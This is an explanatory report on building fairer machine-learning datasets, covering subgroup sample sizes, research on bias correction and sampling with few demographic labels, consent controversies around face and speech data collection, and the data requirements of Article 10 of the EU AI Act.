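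Because overall performance fell, the gap may have narrowed partly because results for richer homes got worse. Descriptions that gave both an object's name and its use worked better for poorer homes and only slightly worse for richer ones. A collector could word instructions to photographers in the same way. Asking for "whatever you cook on" might prompt someone to photograph a charcoal fire, which GeoDE's request for electric, gas or induction stoves would not.

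### How quickly combinations use up the data

Narrower labels hide less but leave fewer examples in each group. Suppose that a developer divides people by two genders, five age bands, six skin tones and six regions. That makes

2 × 5 × 6 × 6 = 360 cells

so a test set of 10,000 images has about 28 per cell, even if it is perfectly balanced. If the model is right on 90% of the images in a cell, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. Narrowing the margin to three points either way would take about 384 images per cell, or 138,000 in total.

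With so many cells, some will score poorly by chance. If the model's true accuracy were 90% in every cell, about 19 of the 360 would score 100%, and about six would score 75% or less. A developer who collected more data for those six would probably see their scores improve on the next test whether or not the new data helped. Uncertain labels add to the problem, because a second annotator would put many of these people in a neighbouring skin-tone cell.

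Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give advice on this trade-off. They were puzzled that some studies find that speech recognisers make more errors for women, while others find more errors for men. Their main recommendations are to:

- compare groups that differ in only one recorded attribute, as well as looking at each attribute alone;
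- average each speaker's errors first and then average across speakers, so that a talkative person doesn't dominate a group;
- merge groups that are too small to measure, or that have no reason to differ, such as neighbouring bands of middle-aged adults;
- check that recording quality and the difficulty of the text are similar across groups.

They estimate that each group needs about 35 speakers to detect a difference of 10 points in word error rate. The formula is

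n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between speakers, which they put at 15 points. The two z values set how often the test gives a false alarm and how often it misses a real difference. The figure of 35 fits a test for a difference in either direction, and the one-directional test they describe would need only about 28. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number, to about 140 speakers per group. More recordings of the same speakers help only a little.

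Herron and colleagues applied this advice to Fair-Speech, a dataset of 593 speakers, using three speech recognisers. They first found that men's error rate was about twice women's, and that people aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than other age groups. But the men in the dataset were far more likely to be Black than the women were. When they compared groups that differed only in gender or only in age, neither attribute had a consistent effect. Black speakers still had higher error rates than average, and white speakers had lower ones.

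The comparison by ethnicity is more convincing than the original gender gap, but it doesn't prove that gender makes no difference. Splitting 593 people by five attributes leaves few in each group, so a moderate gap could go undetected. Herron and colleagues also excluded noisy recordings and speakers with extremely high error rates. This reduces the influence of broken microphones, but it could also remove the people whose speech a recogniser transcribes least accurately.

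### Which groups to use when correcting a gap

Sex is sometimes the wrong attribute to rebalance by, even when a model performs differently for men and women. In the earlier chest X-ray research, rebalancing by sex did not close the gap. Men and women had chest drains and heart-monitor wires at different rates, and the models were using these as signs of disease. The gap disappeared when researchers balanced the test images by drains and wires.

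For *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built training sets with this structure from X-rays, celebrity photographs, online comments and coloured digits. In the X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. In 87.5% of the training images, the patient had either both fluid and a pacemaker or neither, so a model could use the pacemaker as a shortcut. This pattern held for 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test images, pacemakers were unrelated to fluid.

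The researchers then applied standard correction methods using different groupings. The table shows averages over the four datasets for two methods that change how much weight each group gets in training. The "comparison attribute" is the one that showed the gap (sex, for the X-rays). Accuracy and gap are for the groups defined by that attribute.

| Groups used for the correction | Worst-group accuracy | Gap, in points |
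|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Comparison attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Comparison attribute and correct answer | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Shortcut and correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |

Correcting by the attribute that showed the gap worked no better than correcting by random groups, because it left the shortcut in place. Grouping patients by pacemaker status and illness worked much better, and results barely changed until more than 10% of these group labels were wrong.

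The evidence for better worst-group accuracy is stronger than the evidence for a smaller gap. Before any correction, the test gap was 19 points for the coloured digits and five for the X-rays, but less than one point for the comments and celebrity photographs, so the digits account for most of the average. The researchers also knew what the shortcut was because they had created it, whereas in a hospital somebody would first have to discover that the model was relying on pacemakers. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* therefore recommends looking for the cause of a gap before correcting it, and suggests leaving the model as it is if nobody knows whether the available labels are related to that cause. This advice applies to shortcuts; if a group's accuracy is low because the group is nearly absent from the training data, its own label is still the obvious one to use.

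### Sampling with few or no labels

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) sorts methods for handling incomplete demographic data into six families, but many of them change the training procedure rather than the choice of training examples. For sampling, developers have tried labelling only a set that resembles the test data, labelling a tiny part of the training data, guessing the labels, and using census figures.

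**Labels on a validation set.** In *Fairness Without Harm*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) choose new training examples without knowing which group each belongs to. They need group labels only for a validation set, a small collection of examples kept out of training.

1. Train a first model on the existing data.
2. For each candidate example, guess the correct answer and estimate how training on it would change the model's error and the gap between groups on the validation set.
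3. Choose the examples that should narrow the gap most without raising the error.
4. Ask annotators for the true answers, and discard examples that no longer meet the condition.
5. Train on the rest and repeat, rejecting any update that lowers validation accuracy too far.

The estimate in the second step uses gradients, which show how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect a measure such as error:

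change in gap ≈ −η × Σ (gradient of error on the new example · gradient of the gap measure on each validation example)

Here η is the size of a training step. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the new example should narrow the gap.

In tests on celebrity photographs and data on income and reoffending, this generally gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than random selection. Pang and colleagues report that it still worked when they cut the validation set to about 400 photographs, a fifth of its usual size. For a smile-detection model, though, the gap between men and women in how often it predicted a smile rose from 8.4 to 11.7 points, and the gap in true positive rates rose from 3.1 to 5.7. The method assumes that the validation labels are correct and that the validation set resembles the people the model will serve. A group that makes up 1% of a 400-photograph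 set is represented by only four photographs.

Lee, Hong and Morgenstern (2024), in *Fairness through partial awareness*, started with a large model trained without demographic labels. They added new labelled examples equal to 0.1% of the dataset and report a 40% gain in worst-group accuracy. *Fair Machine Learning under Limited Demographically Labeled Data* (2021) similarly reports that knowing the demographic attributes of 0.1% of the training data was enough to beat methods that used none. These results are encouraging because a developer with a dataset of 100,000 people would need to ask only 100 of them. However, the results depend on having enough members of the worst-served group among the people labelled. If that group is very rare, a developer would have to seek out its members instead of sampling at random.

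**Guessed labels.** *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) found that a classifier's guesses about people's attributes can make a model fairer, but true labels give a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Using only the confident guesses helped, but this approach assumes that people who are easy to classify are typical of their group. Khan and Fu's results cast doubt on that assumption, since a set limited to faces on which classifiers agree would include most of the Gambians and leave out many of the Ethiopians.

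Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, used a model's guesses to balance its training data. The model classified faces as male or female and did badly on East Asian women. They had it guess the gender of unlabelled photographs from FairFace, then retrained it on equal numbers of photographs it had confidently classified as male and as female. They tested the retrained model on 2,504 faces, most of them East Asian.

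| Training | Overall accuracy | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.3% | 97.9% | 48.6% |
| Guesses, not balanced | 75.7% | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| Guesses, balanced | 79.8% | 82.4% | 77.3% |
| Guesses, balanced, with adjustable confidence limits | 83.4% | 89.6% | 77.1% |
| True labels | 87.5% | 95.4% | 79.7% |

Dong and colleagues emphasise the third row, where the gap fell from 49 points to five. But men's accuracy fell by more than 15 points. The model in the fourth row was almost as accurate for women and seven points more accurate for men, so it is better despite its larger gap.

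The method assumes that the unlabelled photographs are varied and that the model's confident guesses are mostly right. When the unlabelled photographs showed only East Asian women, balancing cut women's accuracy from 74.6% to 44.1%, presumably because every "male" guess was wrong. The results also seem erratic. With the same settings as in the third row, but a gender-balanced half of FairFace instead of the whole set, women's accuracy was only 61.3%.

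**Census-based proxies.** In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict where people will go next, using phone location data from 4.9 million people in Texas. The data didn't include race, so they inferred each person's home area from where the phone was at night and used the census to find the area's racial mix. They then estimated the models' accuracy for each racial group by averaging accuracy across areas, weighting each area by how many members of the group live there.

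This method assumes that the phone users in an area are a random sample of its residents, and that the model is equally accurate for every group within an area. The second assumption can greatly affect the estimated gap between groups. Suppose two areas have equal numbers of users. The first is 80% white and the model's accuracy there is 40%, while the second is 20% white and the accuracy there is 30%. The method estimates an accuracy of 38% for white people and 32% for everyone else, a gap of six points. But the model would also be 40% and 30% accurate in these areas if its accuracy depended only on race, at 43.3% for white people and 26.7% for everyone else, so the area data can't be used to tell whether the gap is six points or nearly 17.

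Using larger areas makes the differences between groups look even smaller. Estimated accuracy was 39.0% for white people and 33.5% for Black people with areas similar to postcodes, compared with 38.3% and 35.1% with whole counties.

To choose whose data to collect, Kumar and colleagues needed a label for each person. They grouped people with similar patterns of movement into four clusters, sized to match the census shares of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. They then collected data in batches, favouring clusters with low accuracy and few people in the training set so far. In one Texas county, this cut the sum of the accuracy gaps between all pairs of clusters from 25.2 to 15.8 points for one model, with overall accuracy unchanged at about 50%. For a second model, the sum fell only from 21.2 to 19.6.

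Accuracy in the first model rose by about two points for the two worst-served clusters and fell by only 0.3 points for the best-served one, so the sampling method appears to work for the clusters. It is unknown whether it helps the racial groups the clusters are named after. The method relies on the assumption that people of the same race move around in similar ways, and Kumar and colleagues had no individual records of race to check this. They suggest comparing the clusters with survey answers, which would require surveying at least some of the users.

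## Cases of collecting data from under-represented people

Surveying users about their race, photographing their faces and recording their speech all require their cooperation. Some companies have tried to make their products work for more people by collecting data from those people without properly asking for their consent. Others have obtained consent when building their datasets, which takes more time and money.

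Reports on these projects are good evidence of what a collection cost, whether it was practical and whom it harmed. None of them compares a model trained with the new data to one trained without it, so they are weak evidence on whether the collection made models fairer.

### IBM's Diversity in Faces

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of measurements of about a million faces in photographs from the website Flickr. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity in Faces* that more than 80% of the faces were lighter-skinned in six of the eight face datasets they compared. They hoped to address this imbalance and the lack of an agreed way to measure whether a set of faces was diverse enough. They doubted that age, sex and skin colour would be enough to measure it.

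The researchers started from 100 million Flickr photographs that Yahoo, then Flickr's owner, released in 2014. Their software kept pictures that were still online under a Creative Commons licence, which lets people reuse a work for free on certain conditions. It then found the faces, discarded any that were small, blurred or turned away, and described the rest in ten ways, including the distances between features, facial symmetry, skin colour and estimated age.

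IBM did not select faces to make its Diversity in Faces dataset more diverse. Merler and colleagues expected the mix of faces to follow Flickr's and acknowledged that it was not fully balanced. The dataset was therefore a tool for studying diversity, and training on it would not necessarily have corrected the imbalance that prompted IBM to create it.

A Creative Commons licence is the photographer's copyright permission and doesn't show that the people in the picture agreed to anything. According to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019), IBM did not have express consent from the photographers or their subjects. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among the ten most common tags in a sample of the pictures.

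In March 2019, NBC News revealed that IBM had used Flickr photos to train image recognition technology without users' consent. Greg Peverill-Conti, who had taken more than 700 of the photos, said that none of the people in them knew about this use. IBM replied that anyone could opt out, according to ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent*. But opting out was "almost impossible", according to the NBC report quoted in Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, because photographers had to email IBM links to the photos they wanted removed. Someone who appeared in a stranger's photo would have had even less chance of finding it.

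### The lawsuits over the dataset

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to inform people and get a written release before collecting biometric data such as face measurements. In 2020 Illinois residents sued IBM, seeking $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. IBM argued that the law exempts photographs, but the judge rejected this and let most of the claims proceed (Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*). The residents also sued four other companies for using the dataset.

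| Company | How the case ended |
|---|---|
| IBM | Both sides agreed to dismiss it |
| FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to dismiss it |
| Microsoft | The court ruled for Microsoft in 2022 |
| Amazon | The court ruled for Amazon |
| Google | The court dismissed it in March 2024, but the residents amended their complaint and Google later settled |

The terms of Google's settlement are not public, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. None of these outcomes determined whether IBM had broken the law.

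Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* gives two main reasons why Microsoft and Amazon won. The events had not taken place mainly in Illinois, and the companies had not profited unfairly, because their staff had not used the face measurements or trained their products on the dataset. A company that had used the data to make its product fairer would have had a weaker defence.

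*Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for Microsoft, includes a rare account of what happened to a dataset after its release. IBM sent the dataset free to researchers who filled in a questionnaire and promised not to identify anyone or use it commercially. Two people working with Microsoft downloaded it in February 2019. A contractor who wanted to compare face recognition products found the pictures poor in quality and too unlike passport photographs. An intern who needed several pictures of each person gave up after about half an hour. Neither wanted the measurements, which were the reason IBM had made the dataset.

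Microsoft later found the intern's copy on a server in New York but could not confirm where the contractor had stored his. IBM could remove a face from its own files but had little control over copies like these. One of the two men who sued, Tim Janecyk, had photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names, so he could not have told them they were in the dataset either.

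### Face scans for a Google phone

In 2019, Google was developing the Pixel 4, a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face, and wanted this feature to work for people with darker skin. Unlike IBM, it paid for new scans of people it had chosen to include.

In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that workers hired through the staffing company Randstad had been offering people $5 gift cards for these scans. Former workers said they were told to look for people with darker skin, and that one team went to Atlanta to find Black people, including homeless people. Some also said they had misled people about what the phone was recording. Google suspended the collection and said it was investigating.

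The account rests mainly on what former workers told one newspaper. If they were right, people were paid but did not consent, because they cannot agree to a scan they don't know about. Someone with no money also finds a small payment harder to refuse. The scans would still have counted toward a quota for darker-skinned faces, because such a quota covers who is in the data but not how their scans were collected.

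### Sony's consent-based benchmark

Sony AI took much more care over its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it published in 2025 for testing programs that analyse pictures of people. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, all of whom signed a consent form.

Sony vetted ten data companies and hired four to recruit participants, who submitted photographs of themselves and reported their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Participants earned at least the minimum wage of the country they lived in. The invitation had to warn them that others might misuse their pictures, for example in deepfakes. Sony also obscured bystanders and details such as licence plates and street numbers.

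Participants can withdraw later and keep their pay. Sony promises to handle each request within 30 days. It removes the person's pictures, publishes a new version of the dataset, and emails everyone who downloaded the old version to tell them to delete it. Sony can contact these users because they must register before downloading. Deletion still depends on users following the instruction, and withdrawal does not affect research or products already made with the pictures.

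The licence lets developers test models on FHIBE but not train on it, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. A developer can use it to discover that a model fails on some group, but has to find the training examples elsewhere. The licence also forbids testing tools used for law enforcement, which may reassure participants but prevents anyone from using FHIBE to check the face recognition programs that police use.

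Sony planned its dataset carefully, aiming for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too many younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people. Lighter skin tones are also under-represented, whereas the usual problem is too few darker ones. Participants had to pass a short English test and have pictures from a reasonably modern camera, so the dataset probably also misses many poorer people.

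Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including Illinois. Hutiri and Hoag do not say why the states were excluded, but the Illinois law behind the IBM lawsuits is a likely reason. If so, a law that protects people from careless data collection also kept Illinois residents out of Sony's dataset, even though Sony took care in collecting it.

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $30 per image in the final dataset. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000, bringing the total to about $74 per image, not counting the time of 25 Sony staff. GeoDE's photographs of objects cost $1.08 each. At $30 per image, a million pictures would cost $30 million, which helps explain why developers of large training sets prefer scraping. The comparison is rough, because Sony's figure covers small-scale work with unusually detailed records,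 and a larger project might find savings.

### Speech and text from under-served communities

Collecting speech raises similar questions about consent, but the gaps in the data are larger and few existing recordings could fill them. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) describes Project Vaani, a Google-funded effort to collect more than 150,000 hours of audio across every district of India. Google's local partners record people where they live, and the project aims to capture dialects as well as languages.

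Sampling by district is a practical way to do this, because a quota for "Hindi" alone could be filled entirely in Delhi. India has nearly 800 districts, so an even split would give each one about 190 hours. But the hours don't show how many people are speaking, and extra speakers helped more than extra hours in Yong and colleagues' tests. A district can also contain several languages, and the smallest might get very little of the 190 hours.

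The Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform owned by the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lets communities upload their own recordings and texts and set the conditions of use. A community might, for example, allow research but refuse commercial use. The platform's chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told Pollard that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language scraped from the internet. The platform gives speakers more say than scraping does, but somebody still has to decide who represents the community, and members may disagree.

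In September 2026 the Gates Foundation brought together 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, and African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat. Within five years, they want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented to be able to use AI "in their own language and voice", according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). They plan to build shared datasets, create tests to track progress, turn the data into working tools and protect people's privacy and consent.

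The coalition is responding to a real need. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic told Pollard that the company's products lag in many African languages, and Pollard cites the foundation's warning that a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken as "thrown away water". But the coalition has not yet worked out its governance. Being "able to use" AI could mean anything from getting a basic translation to getting reliable medical advice, and much will depend on the standard its tests set. Models were already improving quickly in languages with little text online, so it will be hard to tell how much of any progress comes from the coalition's data.

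The Gates Foundation's joint statement *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* promises to gather data with consent, make non-proprietary data open to every builder and return value to the communities that take part. These aims can conflict, because speakers have little control over who uses a recording, or for what, once it has an open licence. The same problem arose with Diversity in Faces, in which every photograph had an open licence. A community that wants to keep control may need to restrict access, which would make its data less useful to small developers.

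### The case against counting people

Consent and fair pay do not remove every risk. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that collecting demographic data to make systems fairer can harm the people it is supposed to help, even when developers mean well.

Some of the harm falls on individuals. A record of someone's ethnicity or sexuality can help others discriminate against them, and government agencies increasingly request data that companies hold. Removing names offers limited protection, because the remaining details may still identify people. Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. The US government built a tool called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, it began using the tool to help decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

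Other harms affect whole groups, including people who never shared any data. Andrus and Villeneuve describe how US immigration authorities bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Data from some members of a group can make it easier to track the rest, so one person's consent doesn't cover everyone affected. Companies that hold the data also get to decide what counts as fair treatment. They could adjust a system until it meets their chosen measure without improving it much for the group.

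The main reply is that a developer cannot correct a gap that nobody has measured. Andrus and Villeneuve accept much of this and do not oppose all use of demographic data. They describe a familiar cycle in which a company releases a system, users expose blatant discrimination and the company patches it, while subtler problems stay hidden. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and cities left race out of their records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were to the virus. Companies may even prefer not to know about discrimination, because evidence of it exposes them to legal claims.

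This reply is stronger for testing than for training. Testing a speech recogniser for a large accuracy gap between groups may take only a few dozen speakers from each. A company could recruit that many volunteers, explain the purpose and delete the records afterwards. Labelling every customer by race for training would carry far more risk, and the earlier experiments suggest that it would often improve accuracy only slightly. The reply is also weaker when people object to the system itself. If they object to police scanning their faces at all, making the scanner equally accurate across groups would not address their objection.

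Andrus and Villeneuve suggest having a trusted outside organisation hold the demographic records so that the company never sees them, and using encryption so that the company can calculate group averages without revealing anyone's answers. Adding random noise to the data also protects individuals, but it can distort the results. None of these methods gives people a say in how the data is used, so Andrus and Villeneuve favour cooperatives and trusts, in which members pool their data and decide together what to collect and who may use it. They doubt that companies will cooperate without outside pressure, such as stronger enforcement of discrimination law.

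### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides some of that pressure. Its Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 10 generally doesn't cover ordinary chatbots.

The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Its statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and it must take account of the place and setting where the system will operate. Developers must also record where the data came from, identify any gaps, check for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct those biases.

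The article sets no quotas and does not define "sufficiently", so it leaves open whether a dataset should match the population or include extra examples from small groups. Ceccon and colleagues complain that rules of this kind leave developers unsure what they have to do in practice. The requirement to look for errors and biases at least gives developers a reason to check the labels as well as count people.

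Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU privacy law treats as a special category, along with health, religion, sexual orientation and some other attributes. Age and sex are not on that list. Article 10 lets developers of high-risk systems process special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
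- there are technical limits on reusing the data, and strong security and privacy protections;
- only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access;
- nobody outside the organisation receives or sees the data;
- the developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of its retention period if that comes first;
- the developer records why the processing was necessary.

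A company relying on this exception could not share its data as IBM did. The ban on outside access may also be hard to reconcile with Andrus and Villeneuve's proposal that an independent organisation hold the records. The exception permits a company to use sensitive data but does not oblige anyone to provide it, so the company still has to persuade people to answer.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI in regulated products.

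The European Commission's first draft of the amendment, from November 2025, would also have extended the exception for sensitive data to AI systems that are not high-risk and to organisations that use AI systems made by others. The conditions listed above come from the 2024 Act, so a developer collecting such data would need to check the amended text for the final scope.
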